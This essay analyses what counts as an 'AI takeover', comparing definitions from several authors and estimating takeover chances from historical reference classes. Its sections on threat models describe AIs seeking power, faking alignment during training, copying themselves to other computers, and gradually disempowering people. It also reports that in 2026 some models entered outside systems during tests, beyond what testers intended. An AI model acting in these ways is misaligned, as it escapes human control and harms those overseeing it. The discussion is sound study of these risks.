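Humans sometimes act together across most of the world. Governments that were otherwise enemies cooperated to vaccinate people against smallpox, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Humans deliberately exercised power over another kind of organism, but this required decades of negotiation and work for a single goal. Humanity has no standing body that can make and enforce such decisions.

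Humanity's lack of a common goal matters more for the world's overall direction than for power over individual species. People can decide whether rhinoceroses survive in a particular reserve, even if different people decide in each country. They have had much less success controlling how warm the planet gets, because that depends on billions of separate choices. By the control criterion, particular people and governments have power over most large land animals, but humanity has not taken over the world. Humanity has a stronger claim under the steering criterion if human brains count as a new kind of search, because a new kind of search doesn't require a common goal.

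Humans have displaced large land mammals from much of the space they once occupied, and modern human ancestry has largely replaced Neanderthal ancestry. But neither humans nor their livestock have replaced insects, fish or bacteria, which make up far more of life.

### Dependence on crops and microbes

Vermeij points out that no organism can do anything without a working ecosystem. Humans need crops for food, and microbes to digest it and return nutrients to the soil. Every empire has also needed farmers, so if this kind of dependence ruled out a takeover, nothing could ever take over.

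Depending on others limits a group's power when they can refuse to provide what it needs, as the farmers on the invented island could. Human dependence on wheat doesn't limit human power in this way, because wheat can't refuse to grow. A crop can fail, but farmers can plant something else.

Cattle make up 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than humans, according to Our World in Data. More than a billion domestic cattle are alive, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. But people decide where nearly all cattle live, whether they breed and when they die, so cattle clearly have not taken over the world.

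Microbes are different because people can't replace them or reliably control them. Humans couldn't survive without bacteria, most of which don't depend on humans. Bacteria also evolve resistance to antibiotics. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and bacterial infections kill several million people every year.

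## What different definitions of AI takeover include

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that people could come to live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. This could happen without any machine attacking anyone. Many writers on AI risk instead use "takeover" for cases where AI systems set out to gain power and succeed. Others apply the word whenever AI makes the important decisions and people can't overrule it, even if they are delighted with the results. Forecasts of an "AI takeover" may therefore describe outcomes as different as a massacre and a comfortable life under AI control.

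### Definitions that require an attempt

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the usual worry into six claims about the period up to 2070. The first is that people will be able to build AI systems that plan ahead and understand what power could do for them. The second is that people will have strong reasons to build such systems, and the third is that systems that seek power against their makers' wishes will be much easier to build than systems that don't. The fourth is that some of these systems will seek power in unintended ways, doing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that their combined power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

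The fifth claim is the closest to a definition of takeover. It requires AI systems to seek power, but not to work together, because Carlsmith adds up their effects. Humans have to lose power permanently, but nobody has to die. The sixth claim, that this disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is separate, so disempowerment isn't a catastrophe by definition. Carlsmith doesn't assume that humans should always keep power, and says his concern is disempowerment "imposed on us by artificial systems we've lost control over".

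In later writing, he counts an AI as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to result in takeover. He allows that an AI might begin by wanting slightly more freedom or slightly better odds of survival, but expects it to eventually aim directly at takeover. This test is narrower than the one in his fifth claim. If ten thousand AI systems each took a little more than their owners meant them to have, people could lose everything without any system having tried to take over.

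*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes the danger as "loss of control to AI systems themselves". AIs whose goals conflict with ours may prefer to be fully in control, and so "may choose to wholly disempower" the people trying to control them. The word "choose" makes intent part of this definition too. An AI may use force late or not at all, since it could pretend to share its makers' goals during training and copy itself to other computers afterwards. A person could also start the process by deliberately giving an AI hostile goals, as the creators of ChaosGPT tried to do in 2023. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence as a separate danger.

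In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung also relies on AI making an attempt. He argues that AI with the wrong goals "will try to disempower humanity" because doing so would be useful for many different goals, and that it will succeed if it tries and is capable.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) defines a takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. He is the most explicit about what the term leaves out, excluding cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power from everyone else and cases where the spread of AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape.

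Bales's definition of takeover doesn't require violence. An AI that wanted human labour could threaten people, but it could also get rich and hire them, which avoids the risk that they fight back with whatever AI systems they still control. His definition doesn't require permanence either. An AI has reason to control people only while it is strong enough to do so and still needs their work or fears their resistance. If it became much more capable, it might lose interest and leave them alone.

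### Definitions that require only an outcome

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In the paper, a takeover happens when this AI makes the most important decisions by itself and humans can't interfere. This includes cases where the AI seized control and cases where people gave it control to cut costs or because they were losing to competitors who had already done so.

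For Growiec and Prettner, a takeover can end well or badly. In their tree of possible futures, takeover comes before the questions of whether the AI's goals match human flourishing and then whether the AI can correct its goals when circumstances change. Takeover can therefore lead to extinction or to "cornucopia", the best outcome in the tree. They think explosive economic growth requires a takeover, because waiting for slow human decisions would hold everything up.

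Their definition isn't entirely consistent. In a footnote, they write that takeover requires no hostility, "but only a conflict between its objectives and the ones of humans". But the tree includes takeovers by AI whose objectives match ours, so conflict can't be a requirement. The threshold is also vague, because they mention people giving up only parts of their power to decide. A government that let AI run the electricity grid but not the army would have done that. They predict that takeover will be irreversible because AI will improve so much faster than people, but they don't make this a condition of takeover.

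Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any coordinated attempt by AIs to gain power. They contrast this scenario with abrupt takeovers and don't call it a takeover. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century. A government that lets its people sink into poverty loses revenue, and one that oppresses them may find that its soldiers refuse orders.

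If AI did the work and staffed the police, these pressures would weaken even if elections continued. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded by AI profits would be similar. Each institution also affects the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money to change laws and public opinion, so people can't count on politics to protect them from the economy.

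Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now while AIs make a growing share of the decisions. Their example is Indigenous cultures in North America, which are marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. The example illustrates the outcome better than how it would happen, because settlers and armies took the land first. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

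Usage in 2026 is still divided. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, reserves "takeover" for events in which AI systems rapidly seize control, whereas Growiec and Prettner's April 2026 revision counts a slow, voluntary handover. Surveys and forecasting questions often don't use the word. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that included a question about loss of control causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who thinks this likely may expect people to die out or to survive without power, and may or may not think that the AIs will intend it. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about extinction or near-extinction by 2100, which leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control.

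The table compares these conditions. The last row covers gradual disempowerment, and the others cover takeover or, in Carlsmith's case, disempowerment by power-seeking AIs.

| Source | Must AIs intend it? | Must they use force? | Must they act together? | Must it be permanent? | Must people die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | They must seek power | No | No | Yes | No |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated | No |
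| Bales | Yes | No | No, one system could be enough | No | No |
| Growiec and Prettner | No | No | No | No, but they expect it | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | No | In effect, yes | No |

### What people would lose

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that don't require anyone to die. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach tells players how to train, but doesn't dominate them if they agree to this and benefit from it. An AI that could make people act against their own interests might dominate them even if it never used that ability, much as the queen with the only army on Earth controls countries she has never given orders to. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships and build good lives. *Disenfranchisement* means that humans no longer influence the direction of civilisation.

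People could suffer one of these losses without the others. If AIs left the Earth to humans and settled the rest of the galaxy, people might live well and govern themselves but have no say in almost everything that happened afterward. Bales calls this disenfranchisement but leaves somewhat open whether it counts as disempowerment.

The losses to expect depend partly on how far the AIs' goals extend. An AI that only has to advise on one share trade in the next minute has little use for controlling a civilisation, but one that wants to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, could use nearly everything people have.

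AIs could also gain power without people losing any. Bales gives the example of a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer, which also enables patients to do more. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doesn't define takeover, but his account of power helps explain how this is possible. He defines power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are, and absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring to each other, one person could be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else could prevent it.

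People and AIs might both seem very powerful as long as they agreed. To find out whether the AIs had taken over, we would need to know what would happen if people wanted something the AIs didn't.

The answer may still be unclear, because Tarsney shows that some positions can't be ranked by power. For example, there might be three possible futures. People in one position can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other two equally likely. AIs in the other position can't rule any out but can raise the chance of any one to 60%, which leaves the others at 20% each.

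Someone who only wants to avoid one particular future would prefer the first position, which rules that future out, while the second leaves it a 20% chance. Someone who only wants to bring about one particular future would prefer the second, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. Tarsney uses pairs of positions like this to prove that no complete ranking of power can predict which position an agent is more likely to choose without some knowledge of the agent's goals. If people keep a veto while AIs take the initiative, there may therefore be no definite answer to who has "most of the power".

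### Peaceful and violent transfers

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, calls the term "AI takeover" ambiguous. It brings to mind a violent revolt, but it also covers a future in which AIs gain legal rights and people hire them to run society. Barnett would welcome that future but objects to a violent revolt.

In 2023, Barnett described a mostly peaceful transfer of power as his best guess at how AI could go wrong. In this scenario, AI and robots go from producing 10% of the world's output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People stop working and let AIs make the decisions, though they keep their official titles. The AIs are content to serve them at first, but their values drift, and eventually they stop following human instructions. Humans then lose power or die out, although nobody deceived them and the AIs' original goals were almost right.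 Barnett later said he still largely agreed with this account, but should have separated violent disempowerment from the voluntary kind, which he expects to be good or at least neutral.

He supports this view with a thought experiment about silicon robots that behave and feel happiness and pain exactly as humans do. If these robots lawfully earned most of the world's wealth, he thinks, we would have no more reason to object than if some other group of people had. Anyone who fears a peaceful AI takeover should therefore be able to name a moral difference between the AIs and these robots.

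The argument works well against people who object to AIs only because they are made of silicon, but some moral differences are easy to find. Barnett stipulates that the imaginary robots can feel, and we don't know whether real AIs can. He concedes that a galaxy full of AIs that feel nothing could be almost worthless. The comparison with other people is also less reassuring than he suggests, since many of us would object if a small class lawfully acquired nearly everything.

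It is also doubtful that the transfer would be voluntary. Growiec and Prettner point out that competition may force firms to give decisions to AI even if they would rather keep some for themselves. Suppose that ten firms of equal size would all prefer to keep human managers. Nine replace them with AI and grow by 10% a year, while the tenth keeps them and grows by 2%. After 20 years, the tenth firm's share of their combined output is:

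1.02^20 / (9 × 1.10^20 + 1.02^20) ≈ 2.4%

It started with 10%. Nobody broke the law or threatened anyone, and each of the nine chose to switch. Yet all ten might have preferred a rule that kept human managers everywhere, and the one firm that refused hardly affected the result. Early farming may have spread in a similar way. A transfer is voluntary in any strong sense only if people could have refused it together, not just one at a time.

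A lawful transfer could also leave people destitute. One of Barnett's critics asked about AIs that buy farmland and use it for something else, and another asked about AIs that come to own the rights to all water. Barnett agreed that mass destitution would be bad whoever caused it, but he thinks it unlikely because automation would make supporting everyone very cheap. He expects people to live on dividends, welfare, charity, help from relatives, and jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

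That may well be enough to live on, but it doesn't give people bargaining power. Workers can strike and taxpayers can withhold money, but someone who lives on welfare from a state that no longer needs workers can do neither. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that redistribution may solve the problem of income, but that citizens lose their economic power over the state while the state gains economic power over them.

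People might also be unable to reverse their decision. The owners of a company can dismiss a manager who does badly, but if Growiec and Prettner are right, a transfer of power to AI would be final. The people who agreed to it would be deciding for everyone born afterwards. The arrangement is delegation if people can take the power back, however much the AIs do. Otherwise the AIs are in control, even if people handed over power in a fair vote. A world republic that every country joins voluntarily is different because its citizens go on sharing power after they join.

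A peaceful and irreversible transfer of control to AIs would therefore be a takeover by the control criterion. Carlsmith's 2021 argument wouldn't cover it if the AIs imposed nothing. Barnett's distinction still matters for deciding whether the AIs had wronged anyone, but it doesn't show that people would remain in charge.

Bales considers a case more favourable to Barnett, in which AIs have moral status and outnumber humans in a shared civilisation. It might then be just for AIs to have most of the influence, but Bales adds that this wouldn't make it desirable to create such a majority. This seems right, because an obligation to treat existing AIs fairly doesn't entail an obligation to build billions of them.

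### AIs as descendants

Hanson rejects the idea of a contest between humans and AIs, arguing in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette) that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and that of our descendants, and thinks most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that people are now giving AIs tendencies to value friendship, music, law and much else, and that AIs will tend to pass these on when they help build better AIs.

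Hanson compares people who fear AI with someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth, because people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might attack them. While everyone still lives on Earth, people in space are just one kind of descendant we might have, though it might make sense to take sides once both populations exist.

If AIs are descendants of everyone now alive, their spread displaces nobody's lineage, so it is not a takeover under the displacement criterion. But Hanson's definition of a gene makes descent very easy to establish. Conquerors who destroyed a people but kept its songs and recipes would be carrying on its genes in this sense, yet few people would say that this gave the victims descendants. Hanson also writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation over later ones. But even if evolution did give us an instinct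 to favour our descendants, we could still object to their displacing us while we are alive, just as a mother who loves her children may not want them to take her house while she still lives in it.

Carlsmith answered Hanson in an essay on the charge that people who worry about AI treat it as a hostile "other". He accepts that fear of difference has a terrible history, and he doesn't think it matters whether a mind runs on silicon. But he argues that some differences justify fear, for example if a neighbour enjoys murder. Hanson expects AIs to be much like us because they will fill jobs designed for humans and face the same laws. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued for this enough. An AI can fit into the human economy without having human values. An AI accountant might keep perfect books without caring what happens to its clients. Laws that protect people may also stop working if AIs hold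 most of the hard power.

Hanson's other argument is that our human descendants will differ from us as well. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and he thinks competition and chance explain this better than careful reflection does. Carlsmith takes this argument more seriously. But he concludes that if human values would drift so far that we would find the future worthless even after careful thought, we have a reason to influence future humans too, rather than to worry less about AIs. He admits that the prospect of such control makes him uncomfortable.

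Hanson asks whether we are glad that the Greeks failed to make later people more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should instead ask whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could persuade him that it was wrong, he would be glad that later generations abolished it. Hanson can't easily use this example, because he denies that reflection contributed much to such changes.

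Even if Hanson is right about drift, the arrival of AIs would differ from that of a new human generation. Children start out helpless and replace their parents over several decades, mostly as the parents retire or die. AIs could replace people in the middle of their careers, and everyone else soon afterwards. Millions of families raise each human generation, whereas a few companies now train the most capable AIs. Children also need the same food and air as their parents, so a generation that ruined the farmland would go hungry, while AIs could keep running without farmland.

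Some possible AIs would differ from children in fewer of these ways. If AIs took over jobs only as people retired, and if people everywhere had a say in the AIs' values, "descendants" would be a much better description. The word would be misleading for AIs that a single company trained and that pushed living people aside.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised another part of Hanson's view, that AIs won't necessarily form a single side. Clever people, for example, could unite against everyone else, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. This is a good objection to stories in which all AIs rebel together. It is a weaker objection to the possibility that people gradually lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues describe without assuming that AIs cooperate.

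### Five cases

The definitions disagree most about cases in which people lose power without anyone having seized it.

| Case | Carlsmith | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Bales | Growiec and Prettner | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system suddenly seizes power | Yes, if the loss is permanent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because it isn't gradual |
| Many AIs gradually come to make most decisions | Only if they sought power and the loss is permanent | Only if they chose to disempower people | Only if they actively seized power | Yes, once people can't interfere | Yes, if people lose their influence |
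| A small human group rules through AI | No | No, this is a human takeover | No | No, if the group can overrule the AI | No, if the group keeps control |
| AIs own most wealth while humans vote | Only if AIs sought power and votes no longer matter | Only if AIs chose to disempower people | Only if AIs actively seized power | Only if voters can't overrule AIs | Yes, if votes have little effect |
| AI models enter outside systems during tests in 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

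The sudden seizure is the easiest case. It falls outside gradual disempowerment only because Kulveit and colleagues wanted a term for something slower.

If many AIs gradually come to make most decisions, whether this counts as a takeover may depend on their motives. Suppose that AIs run nearly every company and ministry in two countries, and nobody can remove them. In the first country, the AIs worked towards this for years. In the second, each manager bought whatever software performed best. People in both countries have lost the same power, but only the first country has had a takeover as Bales defines it. The difference matters for prevention, because better training might have given the first country's AIs different goals, whereas the second country needed a rule about which decisions to leave to people.

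When a small group of humans rules through AI, most of humanity may lose as much as it would if the AI ruled for itself. The group's victory counts as a takeover under the control criterion, but not as an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner treat deliberate misuse by people as an additional danger outside their analysis. It could be hard to tell from outside who is in charge. Ten people who command an army of robots are the rulers if they can replace the software that runs the robots. If they can't, and the software follows their orders only when it has no reason to refuse, it may have more control than they do.

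The fourth case depends on what voters can still do. Imagine that AIs own 90% of all wealth and that voters pass a law transferring half of it to people. If the AIs hand it over, people will own 55% and will evidently have held the final power all along. But if AIs also write the laws, advise politicians and run the courts, the transfer might never happen. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a future, in which people still vote but high-level decisions have little connection with citizens or even politicians. Bales might call this disenfranchisement, but it would be a takeover on his definition only if the AIs had actively seized their position.

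The final case has already happened. In 2026, several companies reported that their AI models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models went beyond what the testers intended, and access to someone else's computers is a kind of power. But people could still stop the models, and the damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion dollars, let alone the disempowerment of humanity. Entering a system without permission also doesn't by itself show that a model was seeking power for some larger plan, since it may have done so only to finish its assigned task.

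## What past takeovers imply about the chance of an AI takeover

*Reference-class forecasting* means estimating how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They told researchers that they had finished earlier work one day before the deadline too, so their record predicted the result much better than their plans did.

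The method suits students because they have written many essays under similar conditions. It is harder to apply to an AI takeover because a forecaster first has to decide which past events resemble the arrival of advanced AI, and then which of those were takeovers. There are so few candidates that these decisions largely determine the estimate.

### How the criterion sets the estimate

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a count into a forecast. If something has happened on k out of n past occasions, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at:

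(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every underlying rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before we looked at any cases. With no cases, it gives 50%.

If advanced AI brings another transition like the four on Hanson's 2022 list (natural selection, humans, farming and industry), the estimated chance of an AI takeover depends on how many of those four we count as takeovers.

| Criterion | Takeovers among the four | Estimate for the next transition |
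|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 1/6 ≈ 17% |
| Inheritance | None, if the old medium has to disappear | 1/6 ≈ 17% |
| Displacement | Humans, if replacing nine-tenths of rivals is enough | 2/6 ≈ 33% |
| Steering | Natural selection and humans | 3/6 = 50% |

We can move from 17% to 50% without learning anything new about the past. The percentages also describe different events. The 50% is the chance that the next transition brings a new kind of search, which could happen while people stay in charge. The 17% is the chance that some agent gains power over everyone else, and that agent could be a human dictator.

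The list of transitions is just as open to dispute. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson calls the transitions before farming very speculative. If we drop them, only farming and industry remain. Neither counts as a takeover by the steering or control criterion, so the rule gives 1/4, or 25%, under each criterion. Dropping the two doubtful cases halves one estimate and raises the other by half.

Four cases are far too few to support any of these numbers. Even if we agree that exactly one of the four was a takeover, and accept all of Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the underlying rate is between 8% and 66%. Reclassifying one case changes the estimate by 17 percentage points, whereas with 400 cases it would change it by a quarter of a point. Laplace's rule also treats the cases as draws from the same process, but the origin of natural selection and the spread of steam engines were billions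 of years apart and had almost nothing in common as processes.

A larger sample helps only if its events resemble the one being predicted. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. Events that killed at least 10% were roughly a tenth as common, at about 0.2% a year. If that pattern continued, an event that killed everyone would happen about once every 5,000 years. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, so the pattern must break down somewhere before extinction.

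### Estimates from species, inventions and states

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) combines several reference classes to avoid relying on one. It estimates the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at a very wide range of mental work, causes human extinction. It separately estimates what Freitas-Groff calls "takeover", the share of the resources now available to humans that such AI would control.

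The table gives the ranges for the first fifty years. Some entries are only proxies. For example, Freitas-Groff uses the rate of serious defects in cars, drugs and meat as a rough guide to the chance of an AI disaster.

| Reference class | Extinction, or a stand-in for it | Resources controlled, or a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0–67% | 7.72 × 10^-11 to 50% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0–0.056% | Not estimated |
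| Governments and corporations | Not estimated | 4.7–50% |
| Earlier inventions | 0.61–6.33% | 1.25–17.8% |
| AI systems to date | 0–0.104% | 34.3–69.3% |
| Defective products | 2.1 × 10^-10 to 58.5% | Not estimated |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly capable species, followed by known threats, and averages the results in several ways. The resulting *priors*, or starting estimates before considering more specific arguments, range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070. For AI control of present human resources, they range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16–26%. He concludes that there is a non-speculative case for concern, but that most of the classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom.

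In the species class, the estimate depends heavily on which species AI is compared to. About half of the species of very large animals died out after humans spread, so if AI is like humans, the estimate is 50%. But other great apes are also intelligent, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. Dividing the 50% by the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. These lower estimates apply to a typical ape or primate, whereas people who worry about superhuman AI expect it to be exceptional, as humans were.

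The estimates of resources vary far more. Humans use about half of the world's land, but humans and their domesticated animals and plants make up only 0.016% of biomass by the study's figures. The top of the range assumes that humans will eventually use all land. Freitas-Groff thinks AI is equally likely to get through the equivalent of human history within fifty years or to move as slowly as a biological species and take almost nothing, so he halves every eventual share, which lowers the top of the range from 100% to 50%.

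The bottom of the range appears to be a mistake. The study divides the human share by the number of great ape species (8), primate species (450), great ape genera (4) or primate genera (72), as alternatives. The published minimum matches what we get by dividing by all four:

0.00016 / (8 × 450 × 4 × 72) ≈ 1.54 × 10^-10

Half of this is 7.72 × 10^-11. Dividing by 450 alone and then halving gives about 1.8 × 10^-7, over two thousand times larger. The study's minimum for the first ten years, 7.89 × 10^-8, is also far above its minimum for fifty years, which makes little sense if AI gains resources over time. Even with the correction, the top of the range is nearly three million times the bottom.

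Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary weighted mean for this class is 6%. The geometric mean, which gives very small estimates much more influence, is 0.014%, lower by a factor of more than 400.

The estimate for inventions depends on how finely we divide history. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a starting assumption that favours very high and very low rates. After n inventions without an extinction, this gives a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) that the next one will cause one. That chance is about 6% if we sort dangerous inventions into seven broad types, and 0.6% if we count eighty separate inventions. The results from these illustrative counts cover almost all of the study's range for inventions.

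The 5–60% figure is the share that AI is expected to control, not the probability of a takeover. An expected share of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything, or near-certainty that it controls a fifth. Freitas-Groff told a reader that the figure doesn't rule out human autonomy, because people might decide what the AI systems do with their resources. He guessed, very roughly, that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future. If AI ran most of the economy under human direction, that would not count as a takeover by the control criterion.

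He describes the study as rough and non-academic, and asks readers to adjust its estimates rather than treat them as final. He thinks the figures for known threats are probably too low for AI, since an AI, unlike an asteroid, could look for survivors. People can also only make such estimates in a world where humans have survived, which may make the past look safer than it was. Given these serious limits, the study is more useful for showing which comparisons produce a high or low estimate than for the estimate itself.

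### Two inferences from the same history

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson used the growth modes to forecast that the next transition would take a few years at most and lead to an economy that doubles in a week to a month. Since first movers had gained less with each transition, he expected moderate inequality this time and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

Yudkowsky argued in *The Weak Inside View* (2008) that a trend is a poor guide once its causes change. House prices, for instance, rose for years and then fell, which required no great change in how housing markets work. Human engineers produced the steady improvement in computer chips. He thought that if minds that ran a million times as fast replaced them, progress would have to speed up, whatever the earlier trend.

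Yudkowsky also argued that Hanson had nearly reached his conclusion just by using one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI. Yudkowsky would have grouped AI with the first replicator and the human mind, because all three changed how the search for better designs works. He called disputes over which past events to compare AI with "reference class tennis". People would say that AI had resembled the origin of life if one AI suddenly pulled ahead, or farming if the whole economy sped up together.

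Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that a useful grouping depends on the purpose. Grouping a hammer and a mask by colour may help someone decorate a wall, but not work out what they cost to carry. He preferred categories from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them. This is a good defence of his growth forecast but a weaker one of his forecast about who gains, because he chose the transitions for their effect on growth rates and has only a few rough estimates of what first movers gained.

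The two men's probabilities were closer than their rhetoric. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Hanson also gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. Even if the series broke, then, he must have thought a sudden takeover by one AI unlikely:

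0.01 / 0.25 = 4%

His figures support no more than that, so his confidence came mainly from his view of why advantages spread.

Yudkowsky's precedents support the claim that trends can break, but they are little evidence that a single AI would win. As he pointed out, the first replicator had no outside partners to share or trade improvements with. A new AI would have many competitors from the start. Human brains did spread in a world with rivals, but no single brain took over. To win, a single AI would have to improve itself faster than others could respond, and Yudkowsky bases his case for this on reasoning about how AI works.

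*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues against a later version of that case, from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book compares AI training to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but gave them desires that nobody could have predicted from that. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only genes, while training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. In this respect, training is more like a person learning from their culture, and the culture predicts many of that person's values quite well.

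They also object to drawing a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist people and AI that can defeat them all. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, during which people can notice and correct problems. This is a good reason not to treat the origin of life as a model for AI. But people could use the middle stage only if it lasted long enough for them to act, and its length depends on some of the same things that determine a first mover's lead.

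### Hanson's explanations in late 2026

Hanson gave three reasons why first movers' gains have shrunk: people share information more easily, they depend on one another more, and fewer generations pass during each doubling of the economy. We can check each reason against current AI.

Information about AI spreads quickly, and in 2026 no firm had the kind of lead that multicellular life had over single cells. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months. In September 2026, the top four models on one index of ability were closed and the next four were open.

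Secrecy still matters. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open models and found that none came with the details of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A competitor can run and modify such a model without knowing how to build the next one. Comparisons of released models also leave out anything that companies use only internally. One of Hanson's commenters pointed out that developers can keep their code on private servers, but those who sell access to a model can't keep customers from training other models on its answers without giving up sales.

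The lag also becomes more important as progress speeds up. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months lets them handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the length doubled every month and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 21. Faster progress might also shorten the lag, since imitators can use AI to copy. Hanson's argument from shared information therefore holds at present speeds, but would fail if AI sped up invention much more than imitation.

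For now, countries also depend on one another for computer chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make chips for much of the industry. No country could quickly reproduce the whole supply chain, so an AI leader has to share some of its gains. But people can bargain for a share only if they have something the leader needs. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* observes that predators seldom wipe out their prey unless they have other food, because their own numbers fall when the prey becomes scarce. AI systems likewise currently need people to make chips and supply electricity. This protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects an office worker whose job AI can do, and robots could eventually weaken both protections.

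Hanson's point about generations no longer supports his conclusion, because developers can copy a trained model in minutes. Suppose the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thought it might, and a first mover kept its lead for a tenth of that time. Three days is far less than a human generation, but the first mover could fill every available computer with copies in that time. The number of chips would limit the copying, so the chance of a takeover would depend on who owns the chips and whether others can get them.

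### Could one country or firm outgrow the rest?

If bigger economies grow faster, the country that starts ahead can end up with almost everything. Tom Davidson points out in a 2025 Forethought essay that trade makes this harder, because the other countries can combine their economies. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all the other countries would start about three times as large and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest if they worked together.

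Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that level. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. A quarter of the world can't literally multiply its share by eight. But if we multiply the ratio between the United States and everyone else by eight, we get a similar result:

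(0.25 / 0.75) × 8 ≈ 2.67, or 73% of the total

Hanson found the industrial revolution reassuring, but *History of Transition Inequality* counts the descendants of all Western Europeans. Davidson counts one country's output, which makes the same revolution a precedent for a large lead.

The leader would still have to stop others from copying its technology, which Davidson considers the best objection to his argument. American firms would want to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and foreign firms could take new robots apart to learn how they work. A government could forbid the sales, but it would lose income and would probably face opposition at home. Davidson thinks a determined effort to prevent copying is most likely to come from a group that has seized power in a coup, or from an alliance that wants to outgrow its authoritarian rivals.

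Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would be very hard to catch. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of this energy. But if it had 90% of world output, claiming the same share of the energy could preserve its lead even after rivals caught up technologically.

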